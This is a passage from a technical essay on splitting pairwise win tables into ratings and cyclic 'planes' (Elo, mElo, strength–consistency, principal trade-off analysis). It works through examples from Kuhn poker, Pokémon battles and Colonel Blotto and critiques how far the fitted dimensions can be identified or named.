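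| Match | Log-odds | Rating part | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | 1 | 0.667 | 0.333 |
| B against C | 1 | 0.667 | 0.333 |
| C against A | −1 | −1.333 | 0.333 |

The remainder is a pure cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, even though C usually loses to A in the actual game. A plane fitted to this remainder would place the three players in a triangle around the origin, like rock, paper and scissors. Someone who saw only the plot could easily read three competing styles into it.

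A remainder of zero rules out cycles, but a remainder above zero does not prove that they exist. It shows only that the log-odds are not additive, which can happen without cycles, for example when luck gives even the worst player a fair chance against the best.

The cyclic remainder sometimes depends on the scale used to measure results. In *Elo Ratings in the Presense of Intransitivity*, Adam Hamilton, Kalenkova and Roughan (2024) consider three players who choose only between rock and scissors, with a coin toss to settle draws. One plays rock 90% of the time, one 50% and one 10%. Playing more rock is always better, so the order is clear. The first player beats the second 70% of the time, the second beats the third 70% of the time, and the first beats the third 90% of the time. In log-odds, these results are 0.847, 0.847 and 2.197, which leaves a cyclic remainder of 0.168 per match. Measured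 as win probability minus one half, they are 0.2, 0.2 and 0.4. The first two add up to the third, so there is no remainder. No change of scale can remove the remainder in the A, B, C example, because all three matches have the same odds.

Hamilton and colleagues also propose an index of intransitivity, which divides one plus the size of the remainder by one plus the size of the rating part, where size means the square root of the summed squared entries. Values above 1 mean that the remainder is larger. Softened rock-paper-scissors scores 6.4 and the A, B, C game scores 0.55. A group of identical players scores exactly 1, so a value near 1 may mean either that the two parts are equally large or that both are tiny. Like the remainder, the index responds to any failure to add up, whether or not it creates a cycle. In their tennis study, Clegg and Cartlidge use a version of the index alongside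 a direct count of cyclic triples, which avoids that problem.

### Strength and consistency

Bertrand and colleagues drop the separate rating and fit a plane to the whole table. If the items do not surround the origin, it is possible to turn the plane until every item's second coordinate is positive. Dividing the first coordinate by the second then gives a score they call strength, and the second coordinate itself is the item's consistency. The cross product becomes

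log-odds that i beats j = consistency_i × consistency_j × (strength_i − strength_j)

The stronger player is always the favourite, and consistency determines by how much. A highly consistent player beats weaker opponents more often and loses to stronger ones more often. If every player has a consistency of 1, the model is the same as the Bradley–Terry model.

The A, B, C game fits exactly with strengths of 0.5, 0 and −0.5 and consistencies of 1, 2 and 1. For A against B, 1 × 2 × 0.5 = 1, and for A against C, 1 × 1 × 1 = 1, so the false cycle disappears. But one plane can fit any table of three items, so the exact fit doesn't show that B is twice as consistent as the others. Strengths of 0.333, 0 and −1 with consistencies of 1.5, 2 and 0.5 give the same predictions and the same order of strengths, but now A is three times as consistent as C. Bertrand and colleagues rule out this second solution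 by requiring the two lists of coordinates to be at right angles to each other, a convention that match results can't test.

Even if the data did determine consistency, it would not behave like a value, because more of it is a disadvantage against stronger opponents.

Bertrand and colleagues tested their method on tables of results between programs in many games, hiding 20% of the entries and predicting them from the rest. On average, it had a lower squared error than Elo or mElo, although it used one number fewer per player than mElo. The gains were largest in games that researchers regard as cyclic, such as Kuhn poker, a three-card version of poker. Adding more planes made predictions worse on tables of pure noise, as expected. It also did not help in Connect Four or a small version of the board game Quoridor, and they have no explanation for these two results.

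The comparison with mElo is not quite fair because it uses a version that works with win probabilities, while Balduzzi and colleagues designed mElo for log-odds. On an artificial table that follows the Bradley–Terry model exactly, the original mElo would have no error, but this version was off by about 5 percentage points.

The two-score rating uses a single plane, which can represent an order or a cycle, but a game with plenty of both needs more than one. In another artificial test, which mixed a Bradley–Terry table and a circular one in equal parts, Elo's typical error was 19 points and the single plane's was 18. Adding a second plane reduced the error to 5.

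The analysis also covered human play, using 4.7 million chess games from the website Lichess and 1.7 million StarCraft II games. For pairs of chess players who had met more than 80 times, the fitted plane put everyone in a consistent order. The StarCraft results looked less orderly, even for pairs who had met at least 200 times. This agrees with what experts say about the two games, but players who meet the same opponents so often are unusual. The analysis also ignored which of the game's three races each StarCraft player chose, which may have hidden some cycles.

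On StarCraft results, the second number caused severe overfitting until Bertrand and colleagues added a penalty that pulls every consistency towards 1. With the penalty, the method could beat Elo, but by less than in the games between programs. They acknowledge that their scores are harder to interpret than Elo, particularly if the game is not ordered, because then no rotation of the plane makes every consistency positive and the names "strength" and "consistency" no longer apply.

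### Ratings from order alone

Vadori and Savani (2023), in *Ordinal Potential-based Player Rating*, reply that the two-score rating can also get a clear order wrong. In their example, each of four numbered players is the favourite against everyone with a higher number.

| Chance that row beats column | Player 2 | Player 3 | Player 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1 | 94% | 60% | 73% |
| Player 2 | | 53% | 53% |
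| Player 3 | | | 81% |

Elo, the rating part of mElo and the strength score all place player 3 above player 2. Whether this is a mistake depends on what the rating is for. Player 2 is the favourite when the two meet, but if everyone plays everyone once, player 3 can expect 1.68 wins and player 2 only 1.12. The standard decomposition can also break an ordered five-player game into two planes, both cyclic. Such cases are rare, but they show that a game can have no cycle even when all its planes are cyclic.

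The proposed solution separates who is the favourite from how big the advantage is. The simplest version, hyperbolic Elo, compresses the win probabilities so that a 53% favourite counts for almost as much as a 94% favourite. It computes Elo ratings from the compressed table and then reverses the compression. With enough compression, a player's rating depends mainly on how many opponents that player is favoured against, which always gives the right order in an ordered game. However, the predicted probabilities are poor. In the four-player example, the method gives player 1 a 57% chance against player 2, when the true figure is 94%.

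Their full method trains a neural network to find an order-based rating, a set of cyclic planes and the curves that convert these into probabilities. For an ordered game such as the A, B, C example, the cyclic part is zero by design. They compared this method with the earlier ones on samples of 50 to 100 programs per game (fewer where the game has fewer strategies), using three planes for each method except Elo. The table gives the share of pairs in which each method picked the right favourite, including both the pairs used for fitting and the 10% they held back.

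| Game | Elo | mElo | Planes only (Bertrand and colleagues) | Vadori and Savani |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go (small board) | 84% | 93% | 93% | 97% |
| Connect Four | 86% | 94% | 94% | 97% |
| AlphaStar (StarCraft II) | 86% | 92% | 92% | 95% |
| Kuhn poker | 81% | 91% | 92% | 96% |
| Tic-tac-toe | 93% | 96% | 96% | 98% |

Extracting the rating first makes almost no difference to how well a method identifies the favourite. The second and third methods score within a point of each other in all nine games tested.

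A weakness of ratings based on order is that all players in the same cycle must get the same rating, however lopsided most of their matches are. Suppose 100 programs are in perfect order, except that the worst has a 51% chance against the best. That one result creates a cycle through all 100 programs, so they must all get the same rating. In the experiments, 67 of the 81 samples had a cycle that included every player, and for those Vadori and Savani set the rating part to zero. In one sample of 20 AlphaStar programs, the method found seven programs with distinct ratings, then a cycle of 12 with a shared rating, and one program that lost to all the others.

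Averaging produces false cycles, and the order-based rating lets a tiny reversal erase large differences in skill. Small reversals are common because observed win rates always contain some noise, so a researcher who wants to interpret the leftover planes has to decide how large a reversal must be to count.

### How the pool and the schedule change the split

A rating is an average over opponents, so it depends on who they are. Balduzzi and colleagues illustrate this by adding a copy of a player. If a second copy of paper joins softened rock-paper-scissors, rock meets paper more often and its rating falls from zero to −0.549, while the rating of scissors rises to 0.549. Based on the ratings alone, scissors would now have a 75% chance against rock, although the original matchups are unchanged and rock still wins 90% of the time. The remainder for rock against scissors grows from 2.197 to 3.296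 to compensate, so the planes change too. Similarly, a developer who adds many near-identical chatbot answers to a dataset could change both the ratings and the planes without any change in what people prefer.

Balduzzi and colleagues propose a remedy called Nash averaging, which gives players unequal weights, chosen so that no player has an advantage over the weighted pool. If several sets of weights qualify, it uses the most even set. The two copies of paper then share a single player's weight, and all ratings return to zero. In an ordered game, however, the best player gets all the weight. In the A, B, C example, the ratings become 0, −1 and −1, so B and C tie even though B usually beats C. A tiny change in the table can also make the weights shift sharply.

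Vadori and Savani report that their ratings are more stable. They rescaled each method's ratings to run from 0 to 1 and added a copy of player 4 to the four-player game. Player 3's rating rose from 0.56 to 0.66 under Elo and from 0.48 to 0.59 under the strength score, but fell from 0.31 to 0.30 under their own method.

The schedule also affects Elo ratings, even if the pool of players stays the same. Hamilton and colleagues study long-run Elo ratings when the win probabilities and the frequency of each pairing are fixed. If the schedule connects all the players, expected gains and losses cancel at exactly one set of ratings. But different schedules lead to different ratings if the log-odds aren't additive, meaning that the log-odds of A beating B and of B beating C don't always sum to the log-odds of A beating C.

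Their proof uses schedules with no loops, in which each rating gap simply settles at the log-odds of the pair that meets. Applied to the A, B, C game, it gives these results:

| Pairs that meet | Rating of A | Rating of B | Rating of C | Prediction for the pair that never meets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A–B and B–C | 1 | 0 | −1 | A beats C 88% of the time |
| A–B and A–C | 0.667 | −0.333 | −0.333 | B and C are even |
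| A–C and B–C | 0.333 | 0.333 | −0.667 | A and B are even |

The true chance is 73% in all three cases. If all pairs meet equally often, the ratings settle near 0.685, 0 and −0.685. These differ slightly from the players' average log-odds of 0.667, 0 and −0.667 because Elo matches each player's expected number of wins instead. The ratings would still differ between schedules with more games, because they are the values that unlimited data would produce.

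The example has no cycle, so advantages that don't add up are enough to cause this, although Hamilton and colleagues attribute it to intransitivity. Tang and colleagues warn that under arbitrary matchmaking, Elo can fail to produce a consistent order even when the game has one. Many websites also pair players of similar rating, so the schedule and the ratings depend on each other. Hamilton and colleagues cite work in which such ratings never settled.

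Missing pairs also complicate the remainder. *Ranking football teams via the higher-order decomposition of performance networks* (2026) applies the split to football leagues and notes that, in general, it has a third part, called harmonic, which vanishes when every team plays every other. For example, if four teams meet only in a ring, no three of them have all played each other, so there are no triples to compute a curl from, but each team could still beat the next one around the ring.

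Developers of reward models also set a schedule of matchups when they choose which answers annotators compare. If the annotators' preferences are not additive on the log-odds scale, comparing different pairs could give the same answers different scores, even with the same annotators and unlimited data.

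## Poker and Pokémon: dimensions that could be named

Researchers who studied StarCraft, tennis, baseball and Go did not name the dimensions they fitted. Strang and colleagues named several in a small poker game and in Pokémon, where players collect creatures and make them fight. They could do so because they had information besides the match results. They knew each poker program's full strategy and each Pokémon creature's speed, type and release date.

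### From a table of matchups to a set of plots

Their method, principal trade-off analysis, takes four steps.

1. Fill in the matchup matrix.
2. Subtract the difference in ratings for each pair, as mElo does, so that only the remainder is left. Strang and colleagues skip this step for Pokémon, to see whether overall strength shows up as a plane of its own.
3. Split the matrix into planes by the standard decomposition, which mathematicians call the real Schur decomposition, and put the heaviest plane first.
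4. For each plane, multiply every item's two numbers by the square root of the plane's weight, and plot the items as points.

The cross product of two points again gives the advantage, so an item has the advantage over those less than half a turn anticlockwise from it. An item's distance from the origin shows how strongly the plane's trade-off affects its matchups, and an item near the origin in one plane may be far from it in another.

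The curl of three items within a plane is twice the area of the triangle they form in the plot. In softened rock-paper-scissors, the triangle's area is 3.30 and the curl is 6.59. A plane's share of the whole table is its squared weight divided by the sum of all the squared weights, so a plane with twice the weight of another accounts for four times as much of the table.

The name alludes to principal component analysis, a common way to summarise a table of measurements. Given 20 measurements of each of 500 animals, it finds the direction in which the animals differ most, then the direction at right angles to it in which they differ next most, and so on. Keeping the first few directions gives the closest approximation, as keeping the heaviest planes does in trade-off analysis. Trade-off analysis needs directions in pairs because an advantage must change sign when the two items trade places,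 and the product of two single numbers stays the same.

A more important difference for naming is that each principal component is a weighted sum of the original measurements, so an analyst can see from the weights that a component consists mostly of, say, body length. Trade-off analysis starts from results alone, so any names have to come from somewhere else.

### Bluffing and calling in Kuhn poker

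Kuhn poker is tiny but still rewards bluffing. *How Far Are LLMs from Professional Poker Players?* (2026) sets out the rules. Two players each put in one chip and get one card from a three-card deck, such as a jack, a queen and a king. The third card stays hidden. In a single round of betting, players can check or bet, and a player facing a bet can call or fold. If nobody folds, the higher card wins. Bluffing means betting with a weak card in the hope that the other player will fold.

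A complete strategy is a list of 12 probabilities, because each of the three cards can come up in four situations (opening the betting, answering a check, answering a bet, and answering a bet after checking). Strang and colleagues trained a small neural network by neural fictitious self-play, in which a program keeps learning the best reply to its own average play. They stopped when even a perfect opponent could gain very little against it, then fixed the decisions that training had pushed to 0% or 100%, such as never folding a king, which cannot lose. They drew random strategies close to the trained one and evaluated every pair, so the table had no gaps.

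They repeated the procedure with decks of up to 13 cards.

| Cards in deck | Probabilities per strategy | Plane 1 | Plane 2 | Plane 3 | Plane 4 | Planes needed for 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 12 | 49% | 30% | 12% | 8% | 3 |
| 4 | 16 | 50% | 28% | 12% | 6% | 3 |
| 5 | 20 | 50% | 23% | 13% | 8% | 4 |
| 7 | 28 | 49% | 25% | 11% | 7% | 4 |
| 13 | 52 | 46% | 25% | 10% | 8% | 5 |

To interpret the planes, Strang and colleagues fitted each plane's coordinates as a weighted sum of the probabilities in the strategies. The fit is exact in the three-card game once the obvious decisions are fixed, and in larger decks it is a good approximation near the trained strategy. They then looked for directions in each plane that depend on as few decisions as possible, because a direction that depends mainly on betting with a jack is easier to name than one that mixes a dozen probabilities.

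The directions Strang and colleagues found concern bluffing and how to respond to it. They describe eight typical strategies, one for each combination of role (acting first or second), honesty (whether the player bluffs) and trust (whether the player assumes that the opponent is honest). Planes 1 and 2 each contain four of these strategies, arranged as a four-way version of rock-paper-scissors.

A simplified plane shows how such a cycle works. Let a player's first coordinate be how much more often they call than the trained program does, and the second how much more often they bluff. The cross product becomes

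advantage of x over y = (x's extra calling × y's extra bluffing) − (x's extra bluffing × y's extra calling)

A frequent caller at (1, 0) beats a frequent bluffer at (0, 1), because calling exposes the bluffs. The bluffer beats a player at (−1, 0) who folds too often. The folder beats a very honest player at (0, −1), whose strong cards earn little when the opponent folds. The honest player beats the caller, who keeps paying to see strong cards. Each of these four advantages equals 1.

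One direction in this plane is what anyone would call honesty, and it is easy to measure by the chance that a player bets with a weak card. But honesty here is only a tactic, which helps against opponents who call and hurts against those who fold. In any such plane, the direction that improves a player's results depends only on the opponent, and Lechon-Alonso and colleagues derive planes from this requirement. If the opponents surround the origin, no direction helps against all of them.

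The pattern of decisions behind plane 1 also appeared in the larger decks. That is good evidence for the name, because each deck had its own training run and sample of strategies. However, every sample consisted of small departures from near-perfect play. Among beginners, some of whom fold kings, differences in skill would probably matter more than bluffing, and the heaviest plane might simply rank the players.

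### Speed, type and release date in Pokémon

The Pokémon data come from Kaggle, a website that hosts datasets. They cover 800 creatures, but Strang and colleagues removed the 65 "legendary" ones to simplify the analysis and used 50,000 battles among the other 735. In each battle, two creatures take turns attacking until one runs out of hit points. The data include each creature's type (such as fire, water or grass), hit points, speed, two attack figures and two defence figures.

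In plane 1, all the creatures lie on a curve that does not go around the origin, so the plane puts them in a consistent order. Their position along the curve closely follows their speed, which largely determines who attacks first.

In plane 2, the creatures cluster by type. The game's designers gave each type strengths and weaknesses, so that water beats fire, fire beats grass and grass beats water. Their table lists these as damage multipliers from 0 to 2. A fire attack does double damage to a grass creature, for example, while a grass attack does half damage to a fire creature. To compare the plane with this table, Strang and colleagues averaged the plane's advantages for each pair of types. They then grouped the multipliers into five levels and subtracted the reverse entry from each, so that swapping two types flipped the sign in both tables. The two tables looked very similar, but the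 researchers compared them by eye and report no measure of agreement.

Plane 4 corresponds to release date. The publisher has added creatures in batches called generations, and each generation tends to have an advantage over the one before it. A creature's generation predicts its angle in the plane, and its rating predicts its distance from the origin. Creatures with middling ratings are farther out than very strong or very weak ones. Strang and colleagues interpret this pattern as a design choice that makes new creatures attractive without upsetting the balance of the game.

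Other work on what appears to be the same data supports the split between overall strength and type. In *Neural Bradley-Terry Rating*, Fujii (2023) trained a network to compute a single rating from a creature's type and six basic figures, then used it to rate imaginary creatures. Raising all six figures of a steel creature from 70 to 100 increased its rating by 2.52, which gives it a 93% chance of beating the weaker version. Changing the type from steel to bug, with every figure at 100, lowered the rating by only 0.15, which gives the steel creature a 54% chance of beating the bug. Type therefore has little effect on overall strength, as one would expect if it mainly affects particular matchups.

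Those matchups probably decide only a small share of battles. In *Spectral Ranking with Covariates* (2020), an ordinary Bradley–Terry model correctly predicted 86% of test battles. A version that computed each rating from 25 recorded attributes predicted 88%, and 89% for creatures that were not in the training data. Gu and colleagues reached about the same accuracy, 89.5%, with many numbers per creature and a different split of the data. A single rating built from the right attributes can therefore predict about as well as a multidimensional model that learns only from results.

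### One attribute in two planes, two attributes in one

Plane 3, which Strang and colleagues put in an appendix, is also about speed. It adjusts the advantage in plane 1, reducing it when the speed gap between two creatures is small or large and increasing it when the gap is intermediate. It also adds a further advantage for the very largest gaps. On the plot, the creatures follow a full inner loop and then half of an outer one. Someone who did not know their speeds could easily mistake the loop for a new kind of rock-paper-scissors.

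This happens because a plane can represent only certain shapes of advantage. Suppose a faster creature always had the same advantage over a slower one, however small the gap. The table would then depend on speed alone. But with many creatures, plane 1 would account for only 81% of it, plane 2 for 9%, plane 3 for 3%, and each later plane for less. The creatures would cover half a turn around the origin in plane 1, one and a half turns in plane 2 and two and a half in plane 3. Bertrand and colleagues proved that at most one plane can be an ordering, so the later planes, which correct the first, have to look like cycles. This is another reason the number of planes doesn't give the number of attributes.

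Within each type cluster in plane 2, newer Pokémon tend to beat older ones, so this single plane reflects both type and release date.

Another of the paper's examples, a five-move version of rock-paper-scissors, shows the same mixing in a game with known rules. Each move beats two others and loses to two. The ten matchups form two separate cycles of five, which are equally important in the rules. The planes need not separate even equal parts like these, although Strang and colleagues describe the two cycles as a pair of planes, which suggests one plane for each. For the five moves themselves, the heavier plane accounts for 95% of the table and picks the right favourite in all ten matchups. The lighter plane only evens out the sizes of the advantages.

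### How well supported the names are

The names for the poker dimensions are better supported than those for the Pokémon dimensions, because Strang and colleagues knew every probability in every strategy, had a result for every pair of strategies, and fitted the coordinates directly to the probabilities. They named the directions in planes 1 and 2, which together make up 79% of the three-card table.

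In Pokémon, the type plane has the best support because it can be checked against the designers' published table of which types beat which. Annotators who compare chatbot answers don't follow such a table, so a researcher who named a plane in their judgements would have nothing similar to check it against.

The release-date plane is much less secure. Plane 1 has roughly 15 times the weight of plane 3, so plane 3 accounts for about 1/225 as much of the table. Strang and colleagues give this as their reason for leaving plane 3 out of the main discussion. But they included plane 4, which cannot have more weight than plane 3 because the planes are ordered by weight. Plane 4 was easier to interpret, which is a risky reason to select a plane when the question is whether planes can be interpreted.

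Release date also cannot affect a battle directly. If newer creatures win, it must be because of other characteristics, such as attack or speed, so "generation" names something correlated with the cause.

The 50,000 battles also cover less than 19% of the 269,745 possible pairs of the 735 creatures, even if no pair fought twice. *Covariate Assisted Entity Ranking with Sparse Intrinsic Scores* (2024) reports that, in a Kaggle dataset with the same counts, some creatures had no chain of battles connecting them to the rest once 28 creatures were set aside for testing. Battle results alone cannot determine how strong such creatures are compared with the others.

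Strang and colleagues filled the gaps with logistic regression, a standard method for predicting a yes-or-no outcome, but do not say which facts about the creatures it used. If it used only their identities, it was a Bradley–Terry model and the entries it filled in contain no cycles, so the type pattern must come from the battles that took place. If it used combinations of types, part of the pattern in plane 2 may come from the regression, which would weaken their claim that the method found the types without access to any attributes.

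The battles were probably simulated. Both Fujii and *Spectral Ranking with Covariates* attribute the results in their data to a custom program, which Fujii says leaves out some of the game's mechanics. If Strang and colleagues used the same battles, they recovered rules that a programmer had written. That is a fair test of the method, but an easier task than finding out what people care about when nobody has written it down.

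In both games, much of the naming of dimensions depended on looking at plots, and Strang and colleagues leave automatic methods to future work. With 735 Pokémon, chance is unlikely to produce a clear trend in speed or neat clusters of types. The greater danger is that the attribute used to colour the plot is a proxy for another.

Someone with the battle program could settle this for Pokémon by changing a creature's type, keeping its speed and other stats the same, and rerunning its battles. If the names are right, the creature should move to another cluster in plane 2 and stay where it was in plane 1. Strang and colleagues report neither this experiment nor a refit on a different half of the battles. Fujii's test with imaginary creatures comes closest, but it changed the inputs to a fitted network that gives one rating per creature and involved no new battles.

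## Colonel Blotto: dimensions the data do not determine

Strang and colleagues also applied trade-off analysis to Colonel Blotto, a game about dividing troops between zones. They found three leading planes and interpreted each one. But the three planes have equal weight, so countless combinations of them fit the results equally well, and the interpretations apply only to the combination that the software happened to return. Exactly equal weights are rare outside such symmetric games, but nearly equal weights cause a similar problem. A model that puts no constraints on its coordinates leaves even more undetermined.

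### Three planes of equal weight

In Colonel Blotto, two players with the same number of troops secretly divide them among several zones. Whoever sends more troops to a zone wins it, and the player whose zones are worth more in total wins the match. With 75 troops and three equal zones, there are 2,926 possible allocations, and each loses to at least one other. A player can beat any allocation by copying it and then splitting the troops from the zone with the most between the other two, which loses that zone but wins the others.

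Strang and colleagues treated each allocation as an item and drew a random sample of them. Because every result is certain, they scored a win as 0.5, a tie as 0 and a loss as −0.5 instead of using log-odds. Three planes recovered about 80% of the matchup matrix, six about 90% and twelve at least 95%. They describe the first three planes as follows.

| Plane | What differs between the allocations | Example cycle (each beats the next, and the last beats the first) |
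|---|---|---|
| 1 | Whether the troops are mostly in one zone, in two or in all three | (70, 0, 5), (38, 37, 0), (25, 25, 25) |
| 2 | Which zones get the high, medium and low numbers | (50, 25, 0), (25, 0, 50), (0, 50, 25) |
| 3 | The same, in the opposite order around the zones | (0, 25, 50), (50, 0, 25), (25, 50, 0) |

Planes 4 to 12 repeat these patterns on a finer scale, so Strang and colleagues count only three basic trade-offs.

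The plane weights come in equal sets of three, which the researchers attribute to the fact that swapping the zones doesn't change the game. When planes share a weight, the results determine only the sum of their contributions to each match, and the standard decomposition gives no basis for preferring one way of dividing that sum over another. Strang and colleagues acknowledge this and say that earlier work missed it by focusing mostly on the first plane.

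### Mixing two planes

The problem is easiest to see with two troops. There are six allocations, and three of the 15 matchups have a winner: (0, 1, 1) beats (2, 0, 0), (1, 0, 1) beats (0, 2, 0), and (1, 1, 0) beats (0, 0, 2). If a win counts as 1, the table splits into three planes of weight 1, each with one winner and one loser.

Complex numbers simplify the notation for the mixing. A point (x1, x2) in a plane becomes the single number x1 + x2·i, where i is the square root of −1, so an item in two planes is a pair of complex numbers. If two items have the numbers a and b in a plane, the first item's advantage over the second in that plane is the imaginary part of ā·b, where ā is a with the sign of its imaginary part flipped. This equals the usual cross product.

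Two planes of equal weight can be mixed by any unitary transformation, which is the complex counterpart of a rotation. One example is

U = (1/√2) [[1, 1], [1, −1]]

which replaces an item's two numbers by their sum and their difference, each divided by √2. Leaving out the third pair of allocations, the coordinates change as follows.

| Allocation | Original planes | Mixed planes |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 1, 1) | (1, 0) | (1, 1)/√2 |
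| (2, 0, 0) | (i, 0) | (i, i)/√2 |
| (1, 0, 1) | (0, 1) | (1, −1)/√2 |
| (0, 2, 0) | (0, i) | (i, −i)/√2 |

Every total stays the same. For example, (0, 1, 1) still beats (2, 0, 0) by 1, but that margin is now ½ in each plane instead of 1 in the first and 0 in the second.

The match between (0, 1, 1) and (0, 2, 0) is a tie, and both planes originally score it 0. After the mixing, (0, 1, 1) is ahead by ½ in the first plane and behind by ½ in the second. If someone had called the planes "honesty" and "helpfulness", the original coordinates would suggest that neither value matters in this match, while the mixed ones would suggest a conflict in which one item is more honest and the other more helpful. More matches could not show which description is right.

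Here the rules do contain a conflict, since each player wins one zone, but the mixed planes don't track it. When (2, 0, 0) meets (0, 2, 0), each player also wins one zone, yet both mixed planes give that match a score of 0.

A unitary transformation of m planes has m² adjustable parameters. For three planes of equal weight, that gives nine. Three of these each rotate one plane within itself, and the other six mix the planes. Rotating a plane within itself never changes a prediction, whatever the weights, so the results cannot determine any individual coordinate, even when they determine the plane.

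### When the weights are nearly equal

Strang and colleagues expect exact ties between weights to be confined to toy examples, but with noisy data, near ties are also a problem. Suppose the same four items played a game that involves some luck, and the estimates gave (0, 1, 1) an advantage of 0.02 over (0, 2, 0), and (1, 0, 1) the same advantage over (2, 0, 0). The weights of the two planes would then be 1.02 and 0.98. Because these weights differ, the standard decomposition is unique apart from rotations within each plane, and it returns the mixed planes. If the noise had instead made one of the two wins slightly larger and the other slightly smaller, the decomposition would have returned the original planes. Sampling error of 2% can therefore determine whether the "conflict" appears.

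Lee and Chen deal with this in their result about players' coordinates by assuming that every plane has a different weight. They prove that with enough data their method recovers the coordinates, except for a possible rotation within each plane. A mirror image is ruled out because it would reverse who has the advantage. Their bound on the error in a plane is divided by the gap between its squared weight and that of the nearest other plane. If the two heaviest planes have weights of 10 and 5, the gap is 75. If the weights are 10 and 9.9, the gap is 1.99, and the bound allows about 38 times as much error in the first plane for the same amount of noise in the table.

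Weights can be close in practice. In Kuhn poker with 13 cards, the weights of planes 3 and 4 differ by only about 12%. Plane 1, whose pattern recurred in the larger decks, is much better separated.

### Coordinates without constraints

The standard decomposition leaves so little freedom because it requires the planes to be at right angles to each other across the pool of items. Many fitted models give each item 2d numbers and add up d cross products without this requirement, so any numbers that predict well are allowed. These models permit a much larger family of changes, called symplectic maps, which are the linear changes of coordinates that preserve every total advantage.

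With one plane, these are the maps that preserve areas. They can rotate the plane, double every first coordinate and halve every second one, or add a fixed multiple of the first coordinate to the second. The two sets of strengths and consistencies that fit the ordered A, B, C game equally well differ by an addition of this last kind.

With two planes, coordinates can leak from one into the other, whatever the weights. Call an item's coordinates x1 and x2 in the first plane and x3 and x4 in the second. For any number k, replace

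x1 by x1 + k·x3, and x4 by x4 − k·x2

and do the same for every item. The extra terms in the first plane cancel those in the second, so no prediction changes. If x1 was supposed to be honesty and x3 helpfulness, the new "honesty" can contain as much helpfulness as one likes.

A separate rating for each item adds further freedom, because all the points can then move together relative to the origin. Suppose the softened rock-paper-scissors triangle is shifted 3 units to the right, and rock is given a rating of 0, scissors 4.137 and paper −4.137. The new cross product gives rock an advantage of 6.334 over scissors, and the ratings subtract 4.137, leaving the total at 2.197 as before. The other two matches also keep their 90% favourites. But the points no longer surround the origin, and the ratings make scissors look by far the strongest move. Bertrand and colleagues proved a test for cycles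 that checks whether the items surround the origin, so it works only when there is no free rating beside the plane. Balduzzi and colleagues avoid the problem by defining the rating as an item's average advantage. In the blade-chest model, the penalty on large coordinates determines where the points sit.

### Counting what the results can determine

The number of quantities that a complete table of log-odds can determine follows from this freedom. With n items and d planes there are 2dn coordinates. A linear map of 2d coordinates has 4d² entries. To be symplectic it must keep the advantage between every pair of the 2d coordinate directions, which imposes d(2d − 1) conditions and leaves d(2d + 1) entries free. Subtracting them gives

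identifiable quantities = 2dn − d(2d + 1)

as long as there are at least 2d items. For three items and one plane, this is 6 − 3 = 3, one for each log-odds in the table. If every item also has a free rating, the same reasoning gives (2d + 1)(n − d − 1), for at least 2d + 1 items.

In their baseball paper, Spearing and colleagues define the blade-chest model as Chen and Joachims do, but give a different number of identifiable parameters, 2d(n − 1). For three items and one dimension, this formula gives four, but three items have only three pairwise log-odds, which cannot determine four independent parameters.

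| Items | d | Log-odds in the table | Count in the baseball paper | Planes only | Planes and free ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| 8 | 1 | 28 | 14 | 13 | 18 |
| 15 | 1 | 105 | 28 | 27 | 39 |
| 15 | 5 | 105 | 140 | 95 | 99 |

The definitions don't make the formula correct. Spearing and colleagues include a free rating in both forms of the model, although they add that the blades and chests can absorb it. Their formula gives the right count only for the distance form without ratings, with one dimension and at least four items. The error does not affect their predictions, but anyone who used the formula to decide how many dimensions a dataset can support would get the wrong answer.

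In large datasets, only a tiny share of the model's numbers is undetermined. A blade-chest model with 14 dimensions has 127,049 numbers for the 4,381 players in the larger StarCraft II dataset, and a complete table would determine all but 435 of them. Varying those 435 can still change every player's blade and chest.

The actual data determine far less than a complete table would. *DIAL* (2026), which models the verdicts of language models that act as judges, states that determining a model's free quantities requires at least as many different comparisons as there are quantities. The StarCraft games cover at most 61,657 different pairs, fewer than half of the 126,614 quantities that a complete table could determine, so the penalty determines the rest. Lee and Chen call the model "highly over-parameterized".

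Models of chatbot answers start from the same algebra. Zhang and colleagues prove that their model can represent any table of preferences by changing coordinates until the table splits into planes. Any names for those planes therefore depend on what fixes the coordinates.

### One trait, many planes

Sometimes the planes are unique but still misleading. Strang and colleagues show this with a version of Blotto in which the zones are worth 1, 2 and 4. The third zone is worth more than the other two together, so whoever sends more troops there wins. If the players tie there, the second zone decides the winner, and if they tie in both, their allocations are identical.

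One number per allocation therefore settles every match:

trait = troops in zone 3 + (troops in zone 2) / (troops not in zone 3 + 1)

The fraction is always below 1, so it matters only when zone 3 is tied. With 75 troops, an allocation with 30 in zone 3 and 23 in zone 2 has a trait of 30 + 23/46 = 30.5. The allocation with the higher trait always wins, so there are no cycles, and the best plan is to send all the troops to zone 3.

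The decomposition still returns a long series of planes, as it would for Pokémon if a faster creature always had the same advantage over a slower one. Strang and colleagues report that the first plane accounts for 90% of the table and the first two for 95%. These figures are ratios of square roots of summed squared entries. Measured by squared weights, they become 81% and 90%, the same as in the Pokémon case. Strang and colleagues describe recovery in the same terms for three equal zones, so their 80% for that game may correspond to about 64% by squared weights.

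The extra planes appear because each plane turns a difference in the trait into a smooth wave, while the real advantage jumps from a certain loss to a certain win. Approximating a jump takes many waves. Count a win as 1, and let t be the distance between two allocations in the overall ranking, from 0 to 1. For t above 0, the planes add up to

1 = (4/π) × [sin(πt) + sin(3πt)/3 + sin(5πt)/5 + …]

with one term per plane.

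| Distance in the ranking | Plane 1 | Plane 2 | Plane 3 | Sum of three planes | True advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.393 | 0.343 | 0.255 | 0.991 | 1 |
| 30% | 1.030 | 0.131 | −0.255 | 0.907 | 1 |
| 50% | 1.273 | −0.424 | 0.255 | 1.103 | 1 |

Plane 1 makes the advantage too small for neighbours in the ranking and too large for allocations half the ranking apart. Plane 2 corrects both errors. On its own, Plane 2 puts the better allocation at a disadvantage of 0.424 in the last row.

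More accuracy requires more of these corrections. Reaching 99% accuracy, measured by squared weights, takes about 21 planes, and reproducing the results for all 2,926 allocations exactly takes 1,463. If the advantage were a single sine wave of the difference in the trait, one plane would be enough. Strang and colleagues accept that their count of planes overstates the complexity of this game. They also doubt whether perpendicular planes are the right way to define separate trade-offs, since the later planes for equal zones look like finer copies of the first three.

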